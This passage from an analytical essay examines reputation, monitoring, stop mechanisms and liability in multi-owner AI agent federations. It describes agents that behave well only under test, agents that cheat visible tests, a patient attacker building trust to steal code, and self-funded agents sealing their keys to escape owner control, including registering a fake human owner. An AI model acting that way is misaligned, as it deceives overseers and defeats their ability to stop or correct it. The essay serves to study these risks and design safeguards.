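Earning a high reputation may not cost an attacker much. Under the beta model, a new node needs eight perfect jobs to reach a reputation score of 0.9. If each job pays five and a half cents, roughly the average x402 payment, the attacker does 44 cents' worth of work and gets paid for it.

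Long records also provide little evidence about rare misconduct. A node that steals data on one job in 170, chosen at random, has about a 5% chance of completing 500 jobs without stealing any. In practice, detection is imperfect and the node can choose the most valuable job, so the true risk is higher.

Some evidence from practice supports this objection. In *Behavioral trust scoring for multi-agent conversations*, an online discussion among developers, a contributor who had tested paid agent services described servers that returned safe results during inspection, then changed their behaviour once the client had committed to a paid call. The contributor also noted that a fixed pass mark gives an attacker a clear target. This is one practitioner's account, so it shows that the tactic occurs but not how common it is.

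A defender of reputation could reply that a record doesn't have to reveal a node's intentions. A node that earns money from its good name has a reason to protect it, whether or not it is honest at heart. This is the same reasoning as for a deposit, with the record in place of the money:

value of the record × chance of losing it ≥ gain from one betrayal

Suppose a good record is worth $1,000 in future profit to Birch, and checking a job always reveals any cheating. If Birch could gain $50 by cheating, the company has to check at least 5% of Birch's jobs to deter it. If the gain is $500, the company has to check at least half. If Birch could sell the source code for $5,000, even checking every job afterwards would not deter it, because Birch would gain more than it lost.

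The record is also worth no more than the work needed to build another one. If Birch can return under a new name and qualify again with eight small jobs, it has little to lose. Higher privileges then increase what Birch could gain from a betrayal without increasing the penalty to match. Reputation can therefore deter small betrayals by established nodes, but it is a weak safeguard for access to anything worth far more than the node's record.

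### When refusal costs trust

Votes can also reward nodes for pleasing their clients. Suppose a client asks two auditor nodes, Alder and Birch, to leave an embarrassing flaw out of a report that investors will read. Alder refuses and Birch agrees. If the client rates them, Alder gets the worse vote.

If the software counts refusals as failures, a node that refuses a quarter of its requests but is otherwise perfect scores 0.9 under Ruflo's formula. A node that carries out every request, and loses half its integrity marks as a result, also scores 0.9, so a permission rule based on the total score would treat the two nodes alike.

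Ruflo also screens incoming messages for hidden instructions that might hijack an agent. An auditor that finds such an instruction in a client's code may have to quote it in its report. A crude filter could classify the quotation as an attack and lower the auditor's threat mark.

Several earlier findings suggest this concern is realistic. eBay users seem to have punished complaints, and Johnson's voting system reduces the influence of an agent that correctly opposes the majority. In Vaid's experiments, a client that counted visible tests passed would have given full marks to the agents that cheated and a lower score to Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test. This evidence is indirect because none of it measures how agents with separate owners rate one another's refusals.

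Scoring authorities can have the same bias as clients. Hood warns that a score based mainly on compliance with the issuer's own policies shows whether the issuer trusts the agent, not whether the agent deserves trust. An issuer that disliked complaints could count them as poor compliance.

Leaving refusals out of the success rate is one possible remedy, but a node could then refuse every difficult job to protect its average, and some refusals are bad service. A separate count of refusals would at least let a buyer ask about them.

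Hood's draft goes further by giving agents credit for correctly escalating a decision, or passing it up instead of acting alone. This would reward an auditor for consulting a person about the client's request. However, someone other than the client who made the request should judge which escalations were correct. An agent could also escalate trivial matters to collect easy credit, unless the judge considered each case's difficulty.

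### Checks, limits and human approval

Giving a node separate scores for separate kinds of work makes it harder for the node to earn trust on easy jobs and use it to get hard ones. Separate scores help less when the jobs are of the same kind and differ only in how much is at stake. A node can earn a good auditing score by honestly auditing twenty minor programs, then use that score to get the job of auditing a bank's software and steal the code.

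A federation could also keep separate records by job value, but each record would then cover few jobs. With ten kinds of work, three sizes of job and three strengths of check, 500 jobs would average fewer than six per category. Most nodes would then look like newcomers for most jobs.

*AgentReputation* suggests stronger checks where the risk or uncertainty is greater. This answers the objection only if the value of the access affects the checks more than the node's score does. AEGIS (2026), a proposed governance protocol, lets an actor's trust score influence whether human review is needed and how closely the actor is monitored. If a high score reduces both, an attacker who patiently builds one gains access and also faces less scrutiny. A safer rule would let a good record reduce checks on small jobs but never on those where one betrayal could do serious damage.

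Some checks don't depend on votes. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that sends an agent test requests. Some requests fall just outside the agent's stated purpose, such as asking an agent that reports current weather how much snow Boston had last winter. A language model judges the answers, and AgentTrust compares them with a log of tool calls to see whether the agent did something it hadn't mentioned.

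Sending an agent test requests and checking its logs can expose one that oversteps its role, even if it has excellent ratings. But an outside owner has little reason to share those logs, and A2A doesn't expose them. The tests would also miss an agent that recognised them and behaved well only while being tested. Mixing test requests with ordinary work makes them harder to recognise.

Firm limits on an agent work even if its reputation score is wrong. A commenter on *External Agent Trust Scoring for AI Agent Identity*, a feature request for access-control software, points out that a score describes past behaviour and can't restrain an agent once it has access. The commenter argues for limits on what each session can reach and consume, and for a way to revoke access during a session.

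KavachOS, software that manages agents' identities, applies a limit of this kind to partners. Its "limited" setting removes every permission to write or administer, even those the partner's own system had granted, and caps trust scores at 0.5. The payments company could likewise give Birch a read-only copy of the relevant code without passwords or customer records. Birch could still leak the code, but it couldn't alter the live system. However, it might miss flaws that appear only when the full system is running.

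Human approval for upgrades would slow an attacker that relied on automatic promotion. *trust levels*, the documentation for another access-control system, tells operators to raise an agent's trust by hand after reviewing its record. The system refuses agents with trust below 0.4 and refers the case to a human operator. But a sub-agent can inherit its parent's trust minus a small penalty, so a sub-agent whose parent has 0.9 starts at 0.8 without having done any work.

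Approving upgrades takes much less time than approving tasks. If a federation has 1,000 nodes and each earns two upgrades a year, people have to make about eight decisions per working day. Downgrades can remain automatic, since a delay could cause harm, though a node that loses access because of a false accusation needs a quick way to appeal.

A human reviewer who sees only the trust score adds little protection, because a patient attacker will have an excellent score. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as hidden test results, the operator's identity and an estimate of what the new access would be worth to an attacker. Even with this evidence, the reviewer may still approve a careful attacker.

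An approver can examine the most damaging actions directly. *Trust-Engine* documents a system that controls coding agents. A verified agent can write code and propose changes, but it needs approval before merging a change into the main program. The approver can read the proposed code and reject it, however good the agent's record is.

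## Who can see, stop and answer for a federation with several owners?

No one can see, stop and answer for the whole federation unless its members give someone that job. Each owner controls its own node but not the nodes of the firms its agents hire. When work passed between several firms causes harm, each firm may be able to show that it did its own part properly.

### Seeing: a leak that looks normal in every log

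Suppose the payments company removes the customers' names from 10,000 real payment records and gives the records to Birch to test the code with. Birch hires another firm, Fir, to run the tests. The software rejects records with blank fields, so Fir's agent pays a data service to fill them in. The service restores the names by matching dates and amounts with records it already holds.

| Owner | What its node did | How the step looks in its own log |
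|---|---|---|
| Payments company | Removed the names and sent the file to Birch | A privacy measure |
| Birch | Passed the file to Fir | An ordinary subcontract |
| Fir | Paid to have blank fields filled in | A purchase of a few cents |
| Data service | Matched the records and returned the names | One of thousands of similar requests |

Fir now holds a list of named people and what they paid for. The company would call this a leak, but its log ends with the file's transfer to Birch. Fir's log records the arrival of the names, but nobody told Fir that the company had promised its customers anonymity. No agent disobeyed an instruction, so an inspector who checked each firm separately would probably find nothing wrong.

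The gap exists because A2A hides a supplier's tools and subcontractors, and because firms want to keep their files from rivals. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the difficulty of tracing responsibility among so many agents a "problem of many hands". They propose that agents record their transactions and the main factors in each decision in an append-only ledger, where old entries cannot be changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature than other infrastructure for agents.

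### Signed records

The best available remedy is a set of signed records that no owner can change alone. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built and tested one in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, issues each agent a certificate. The agent signs a record of its prompts, responses, tool calls and results, and sends it to a database that authorised regulators run.

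The software then makes the records hard to alter. It calculates a short fingerprint of each record in a batch of 128, then combines the fingerprints in pairs for seven rounds until one remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. Only the final fingerprint goes on a blockchain that the approved organisations share. Changing any record would change that fingerprint. To confirm that a record belongs to the batch, an investigator needs only the record and seven other fingerprints to recalculate the final one and compare it with the blockchain.

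In a dispute, software retrieves the relevant records, checks them against the blockchain and compares them with written rules, such as a ban on unauthorised tools. A smart contract can then take an agent's deposit or revoke its permissions.

With such records, an investigator could follow the payments company's file from firm to firm. But the automatic rules would detect a violation only if someone had thought to prohibit restoring the names, so the records may do little to uncover a leak that nobody already suspects.

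Hu and colleagues also trained a model to spot trouble early from patterns across agents. Its F1 score, the detection measure used in the Cairn simulations, was on average 15.0% and 16.6% higher than those of two rival detectors. The test covered six kinds of attack, including collusion, but not accidents made up of permitted steps, like the leak. All the agents ran the same small language model.

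Once full, at least half of the batches reached the blockchain within 0.174 seconds, and 99% within 0.323 seconds. These times exclude the wait for each batch to collect 128 records. A group of agents that produces ten records an hour would take nearly 13 hours to fill a batch, and until then whoever runs the database could delete a waiting record without contradicting anything on the blockchain.

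A signature also doesn't make a record true, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Fir could sign a false account or leave out the purchase. The system punishes agents that fail to submit records, but only if somebody notices that one is missing. The data service's own record of the sale would expose Fir, but only if the data service had joined the system.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) recommends making logs more reliable with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program they are running. Fir's partners could then check that the log came from unmodified software. They would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the log would not explain everything. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that a blockchain alone can't establish whether a malicious web page manipulated an agent or whether the agent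 stayed within its mandate.

Privacy is the harder objection, because the records contain the prompts and results that firms joined a federation to keep to themselves. Hu's design keeps the raw records off the blockchain, but regulators hold them all in one place, which would attract thieves.

### Proving a claim without opening the files

Cryptographic proofs might let firms check one another without that database. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a British research centre, gives the example of a manufacturer's agent considering a new supplier. The supplier's agent says its parts meet the specification, its emissions are low and its finances are sound, but the records behind these statements are confidential. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* proposes using an attestation to tie each piece of data to its source, such as a meter or a bank. A proof then shows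 that the supplier's statements follow from the data, without revealing the data.

CCTI announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the Scaling Trust programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), an interview with the programme's director, covers the research and infrastructure that agents would need to coordinate securely. CCTI's central hypothesis is that agents with such proofs can reach agreements that people, or agents without proofs, could not.

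The centre is describing its own plans here and hasn't yet shown that they work. If they do, Birch could prove that it had a good record on earlier audits without naming the clients. But a proof can't make up for a faulty meter. It would also be of limited use after the leak, because Fir could prove that it had deleted one copy of the file but not that no other copy existed.

### Stopping: one switch and a chain of requests

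A single operator can build one system to stop everything it runs. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a company statement from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company says the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to notice a problem. The system covers OpenAI's research work, so it doesn't show that the company could stop every agent its customers have built on its models.

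Suppose the payments company in the federation learns of the leak at noon. It can switch off its own node at once, but the file is elsewhere. The company asks Birch to cancel the work, Birch asks Fir, and Fir asks the data service. If Birch and Fir each take two hours to act before passing the request on, and the data service also takes two hours, the data service stops at six in the evening.

Routing can make this worse. Suppose Fir's owner hears of the leak first and switches off Fir's node to contain it before Birch has cancelled anything. Birch's software detects only that a supplier has failed, so it sends the file to another firm, the supplier with the next-best score. Engineers design routers to work around failures, and a router that can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a breakdown will work around both.

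The remedy is to make a stop order reach every agent working on the task. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to interrupt distributed work, which requires software that reliably tracks every part an agent has delegated to others. They also call for a safe way to resume in case the stop was a mistake. Their proposal is for a market with common rules. Without such rules, the company could still require Birch by contract to report each subcontractor and pass on stop orders, but it would depend on Birch to put the same terms in its contract with Fir.

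Owners could also make nodes stop when they lose contact with the client, as Control Room does when it loses contact. Permission to work on a task could expire every ten minutes unless the client renewed it. Fir's node would then stop by ten past twelve even if nobody at Birch read the company's message. However, a network fault at the client would halt legitimate work on every node working for that client, and a dishonest node could keep working past the deadline.

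Stopping the work doesn't undo it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes rollbacks, which void or reverse what an agent has done. A rollback could cancel the purchase from the data service, but it couldn't retrieve names that somebody had already copied.

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several levels for faults that spread through many nodes. A mild response would raise fees or limit the speed of a few agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. They recommend keeping some triggers secret, because capable agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. Reid and colleagues could not find a circuit breaker that works across platforms, so someone would first have to build one and give its operator the authority and legal protection to use it.

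### Authority that people can withdraw

An owner can also limit in advance what an agent may do. A person signs a mandate that names the agent, its purpose, a spending limit and an expiry date, and other nodes refuse any request outside it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a related design for payments. The agent reasons and negotiates freely, but a smart contract holds its money and checks the agent's credentials, the intent behind the payment and the spending rules before releasing any.

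A check at the moment of payment would have stopped Reid and colleagues' hypothetical purchasing agent from exceeding its lowered limit, but it probably would not have prevented the leak. Buying data for a few cents is well within any normal budget, and no spending rule would reveal what the data was for.

People can't approve every small purchase either. The 11.64 million x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted over 30 days were worth about $21,000 a day, and spending one minute on each would take about 800 full-time workers. Owners therefore have to sign broad mandates in advance and individually approve only the few actions that could do serious damage. Tomašev and colleagues expect human checks to be necessary for consequential decisions but warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people doing the checking.

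If an agent misbehaves, its owner or a regulator can revoke its credentials. For others to find out, the federation needs a shared revocation list that each node checks before it hands over work. If nodes update their copies of the list once an hour, at times spread evenly across the hour, only a sixth of them will have a new entry after ten minutes. Checking a live list before every task removes this delay but makes every task depend on one service.

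Somebody also has to decide who may add a name to the list. If any member can, one could shut out a competitor with a false accusation, but if only one body can, a mistake or a bribe there would affect everyone. A listed operator can return under a new name unless the list identifies the person or company behind the agent.

### Agents that no one can switch off

All of these remedies assume that the agent has an owner who can stop it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, which they consider a near-term possibility.

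Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, explain how an agent could escape its owner's control. The agent creates the key to its wallet inside a trusted execution environment, so nobody, including the person who launched it, can copy the key, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. It rents computing power from a decentralised network and pays with its own earnings. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can revive it years later by sending more. Spore.fun, an early example, began in 2024. Its agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to raise money and create successor agents.

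Sealed hardware makes a log more believable, but it can also leave no way to stop the program running on it. An owner who wants to keep that control has to build a stop command into the program before sealing it.

Most agents are far less independent than this. *Crypto x AI* distinguishes intelligence autonomy, the ability to plan and decide, from execution autonomy, which an agent lacks if an administrator can shut down its server. Modern agents have considerable intelligence autonomy but may have no execution autonomy. Owning a wallet gives an agent neither, although some companies that sell wallets for agents suggest otherwise.

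Even a sealed agent depends on services that other people run. Hu and Fangting suggest a quarantine, in which the issuers of dollar-pegged tokens freeze the agent's money, websites remove it from their listings and data services refuse its requests. This is more practical than changing the blockchain. In 2016, halting a single program called The DAO required a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network.

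A federation could help by refusing to trade with agents that have no answerable owner. Trust scores wouldn't identify these agents, though, because an agent whose owner has died can keep doing good work and receiving good votes.

As an exercise in speculative design, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. They then used language models to help invent attacks on the standard and defences against them. Thieves could forge an owner's death to inherit a valuable agent. In the final round, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks on its behalf and registers a fake human as its owner. This satisfies every rule but leaves no human in charge. The exercise can't show how likely this is, but any register of owners would have the same weakness if agents could pay people to pose as owners.

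### Answering: who pays for the leak?

Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, so a court can't order Fir's agent to compensate anyone. It would have to order a person or a company to pay. If the leak costs the customers $500,000, they would naturally turn first to the payments company, which made them the promise and is the only firm they know.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows other defences, including arguments about who or what caused the harm. So the company could blame Birch, Birch could blame Fir, and Fir could blame the data service or the company's failure to explain what the file was.

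Official guidance also puts the duty on organisations. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which keeps each organisation accountable for its own agents but doesn't settle how to divide one loss among four firms. The paper also cites the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the US standards agency NIST began in February 2026. Technical standards may make an agent's actions easier to trace, but they don't determine who pays for a loss.

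The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury and property damage, but not for a breach of privacy alone. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is more useful when several firms are responsible for damage from the same use of personal data. A victim can recover the full amount from any one of them without first reconstructing the whole chain of events, and that firm can then claim the others' shares.

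The firm that pays first still has to recover the money. Suppose Birch's contract limits its liability to ten times its $50 fee. If the contract alone governs the claim, the payments company recovers $500 and bears the other $499,500. Birch may have a similar contract with Fir, and Fir may know the data service only as a wallet address. Fir would then have no identifiable party to claim against, even if the logs were perfect. Recovering money from the three hundred voters whose ratings won Birch the job would be harder still, since they had no contract with the payments company and may have given honest opinions of other work.

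Some researchers think that better records alone wouldn't settle who is responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that if the combined autonomy of a group of people and agents is above a certain threshold, responsibility can't be divided in a way that meets four reasonable requirements at once: it falls only on those who affected the outcome, it falls on them only in line with what they could know, each share is more than trivial, and the shares add up to the whole. Above the threshold, these rules leave part of the responsibility unassigned. That part grows from zero at the threshold to all of the responsibility at full autonomy, and better audits don't shrink it unless the autonomy also falls.

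The law can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the requirements. Employers, for example, often have to pay for an employee's mistake that no manager could have foreseen. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which holds the firm liable as a single entity, and suggest similar legal structures for groups of agents. The drawback is that someone will sometimes have to pay for harm they could not have predicted or prevented. A federation also has no central company to hold liable, so legislators would have to choose between the marketplace, the client that started the task and all the members jointly.

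Insurance would spread the cost. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers charge owners more for riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, which would give owners a reason to improve the controls. But insurers rely on their customers not all having losses at the same time. If many nodes run the same language model, one flaw could lead to claims from a large part of the federation at once.

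### Names that lead to an owner

None of these legal rules helps a victim who can't find the other party. Agent Name Service (ANS), an open specification, addresses this by tying an agent to a web domain. A certificate lets the agent prove that it holds the right key, and a public transparency log records registrations so partners can check that an agent's registration is current. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the project's own site, describes the specifications as drafts under active development and states that ANS establishes identity, while applications still decide what an agent may do.

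Sine (2026) makes a broader case for it in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard, so this is a vendor's argument. In Sine's example, a company uses an AI agent to choose suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it towards the supplier's products without the customer noticing any change.

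Sine writes that ANS lets a business check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether the operator or software has changed. In the example, the software and name stay the same, so only the ownership check could reveal the sale. That check works if the new owner updates the registration. A supplier that bought the whole company behind the agent might have nothing to update, so the check could miss the sale. ERC-8004's transfer records have the same gap.

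An agent's owner can be traceable without being publicly known. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China in which agents run on their owners' own phones, computers or cloud accounts. A state-run registry issues each agent an identifier, and services that require accountability check the agent's credentials. Two state bodies each hold half of the information that links an agent to its owner. Only judicial and law-enforcement authorities may trace the owner, and they must compel each body separately to hand over its half.

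A node in this system can learn that somebody answers for Fir's agent without learning who, which would suit firms that don't want rivals to see whom they hire. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar and compare it to licence plates, which identify a driver only to those who can consult the register. In the Chinese system, one of the two bodies is the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so the owner's anonymity depends heavily on whether the other body would refuse an improper request. A foreign victim would also need Chinese authorities to help find the owner.

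### Are many owners safer than one?

Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents. For example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, producing a financial report that none could produce alone. A network with enough skills could be generally capable even if each agent in it were limited. No developer would have tested the whole network, and people might not notice when it became AGI.

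They nevertheless argue that such a network may be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because people can set rules for transactions between agents, whereas the reasoning inside one model is hard to inspect. But their argument is about a market designed for safety. That market is separated from the open internet, people check outputs before they affect the outside world, and no agent enters until a central directory has linked it to a verified legal owner. A federation on the public internet has few of these features. Separation also reduces the market's value because, as the paper acknowledges, agents are economically useful only if they can affect the outside world.

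*AgentCity* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of doing without a central controller. It proposes an economy in which human owners are rewarded or penalised for their agents' conduct, which gives each owner a reason to keep their agent in line. It argues that if every agent serves its own owner in this way, the whole group will converge on what people collectively want. The paper presents the mechanism as a hypothesis and describes a planned test of whether agents change their behaviour after their owners are penalised.

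The leak is a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, because each agent served its owner and the harm fell on customers who had no agent in the federation. The sellers' agents in Reid and colleagues' example also served their owners when they learned to keep prices high. Penalties could correct both cases, but someone would have to impose them on behalf of people outside the network, and that role looks much like the central authority the design was meant to avoid.

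Li and colleagues' test with a lying controller still gives a good reason not to rely on a single controller. A 35-second switch also helps only if the company that owns it chooses to press it. With several owners, the others can at least stop dealing with one that behaves badly.

Agents with different owners can still fail together. Schroeder de Witt's *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats the security of interacting agents as a problem in its own right. Vaid's experiments give a reason to do so, since agents that rarely cheated when alone often copied a cheat they had seen others get away with. Adding owners brings in more people who might notice such a fault, but also gives it more ways to spread.

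Oversight raises the same question about concentrated power. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their safeguards need some central enforcement, and warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture it and use it against everyone else. They recommend several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene. These bodies would need a rule for disagreements, such as whether one of them can halt the market alone. Whoever captured a single body could shut the market down if each can act alone, or block a shutdown if all must agree.

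Chan and colleagues focus less on the number of owners than on the infrastructure between them. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that training drivers can't. They also point out that some of this infrastructure, such as agent IDs, is of little use until others adopt it, while a system that lets people review or reverse an agent's actions helps even an owner who adopts it alone. The payments company can't make Fir join a log or a registry, but it can require a person's approval before its own node sends out customer records. That person might have asked why Birch needed real records when invented ones would have tested the code.
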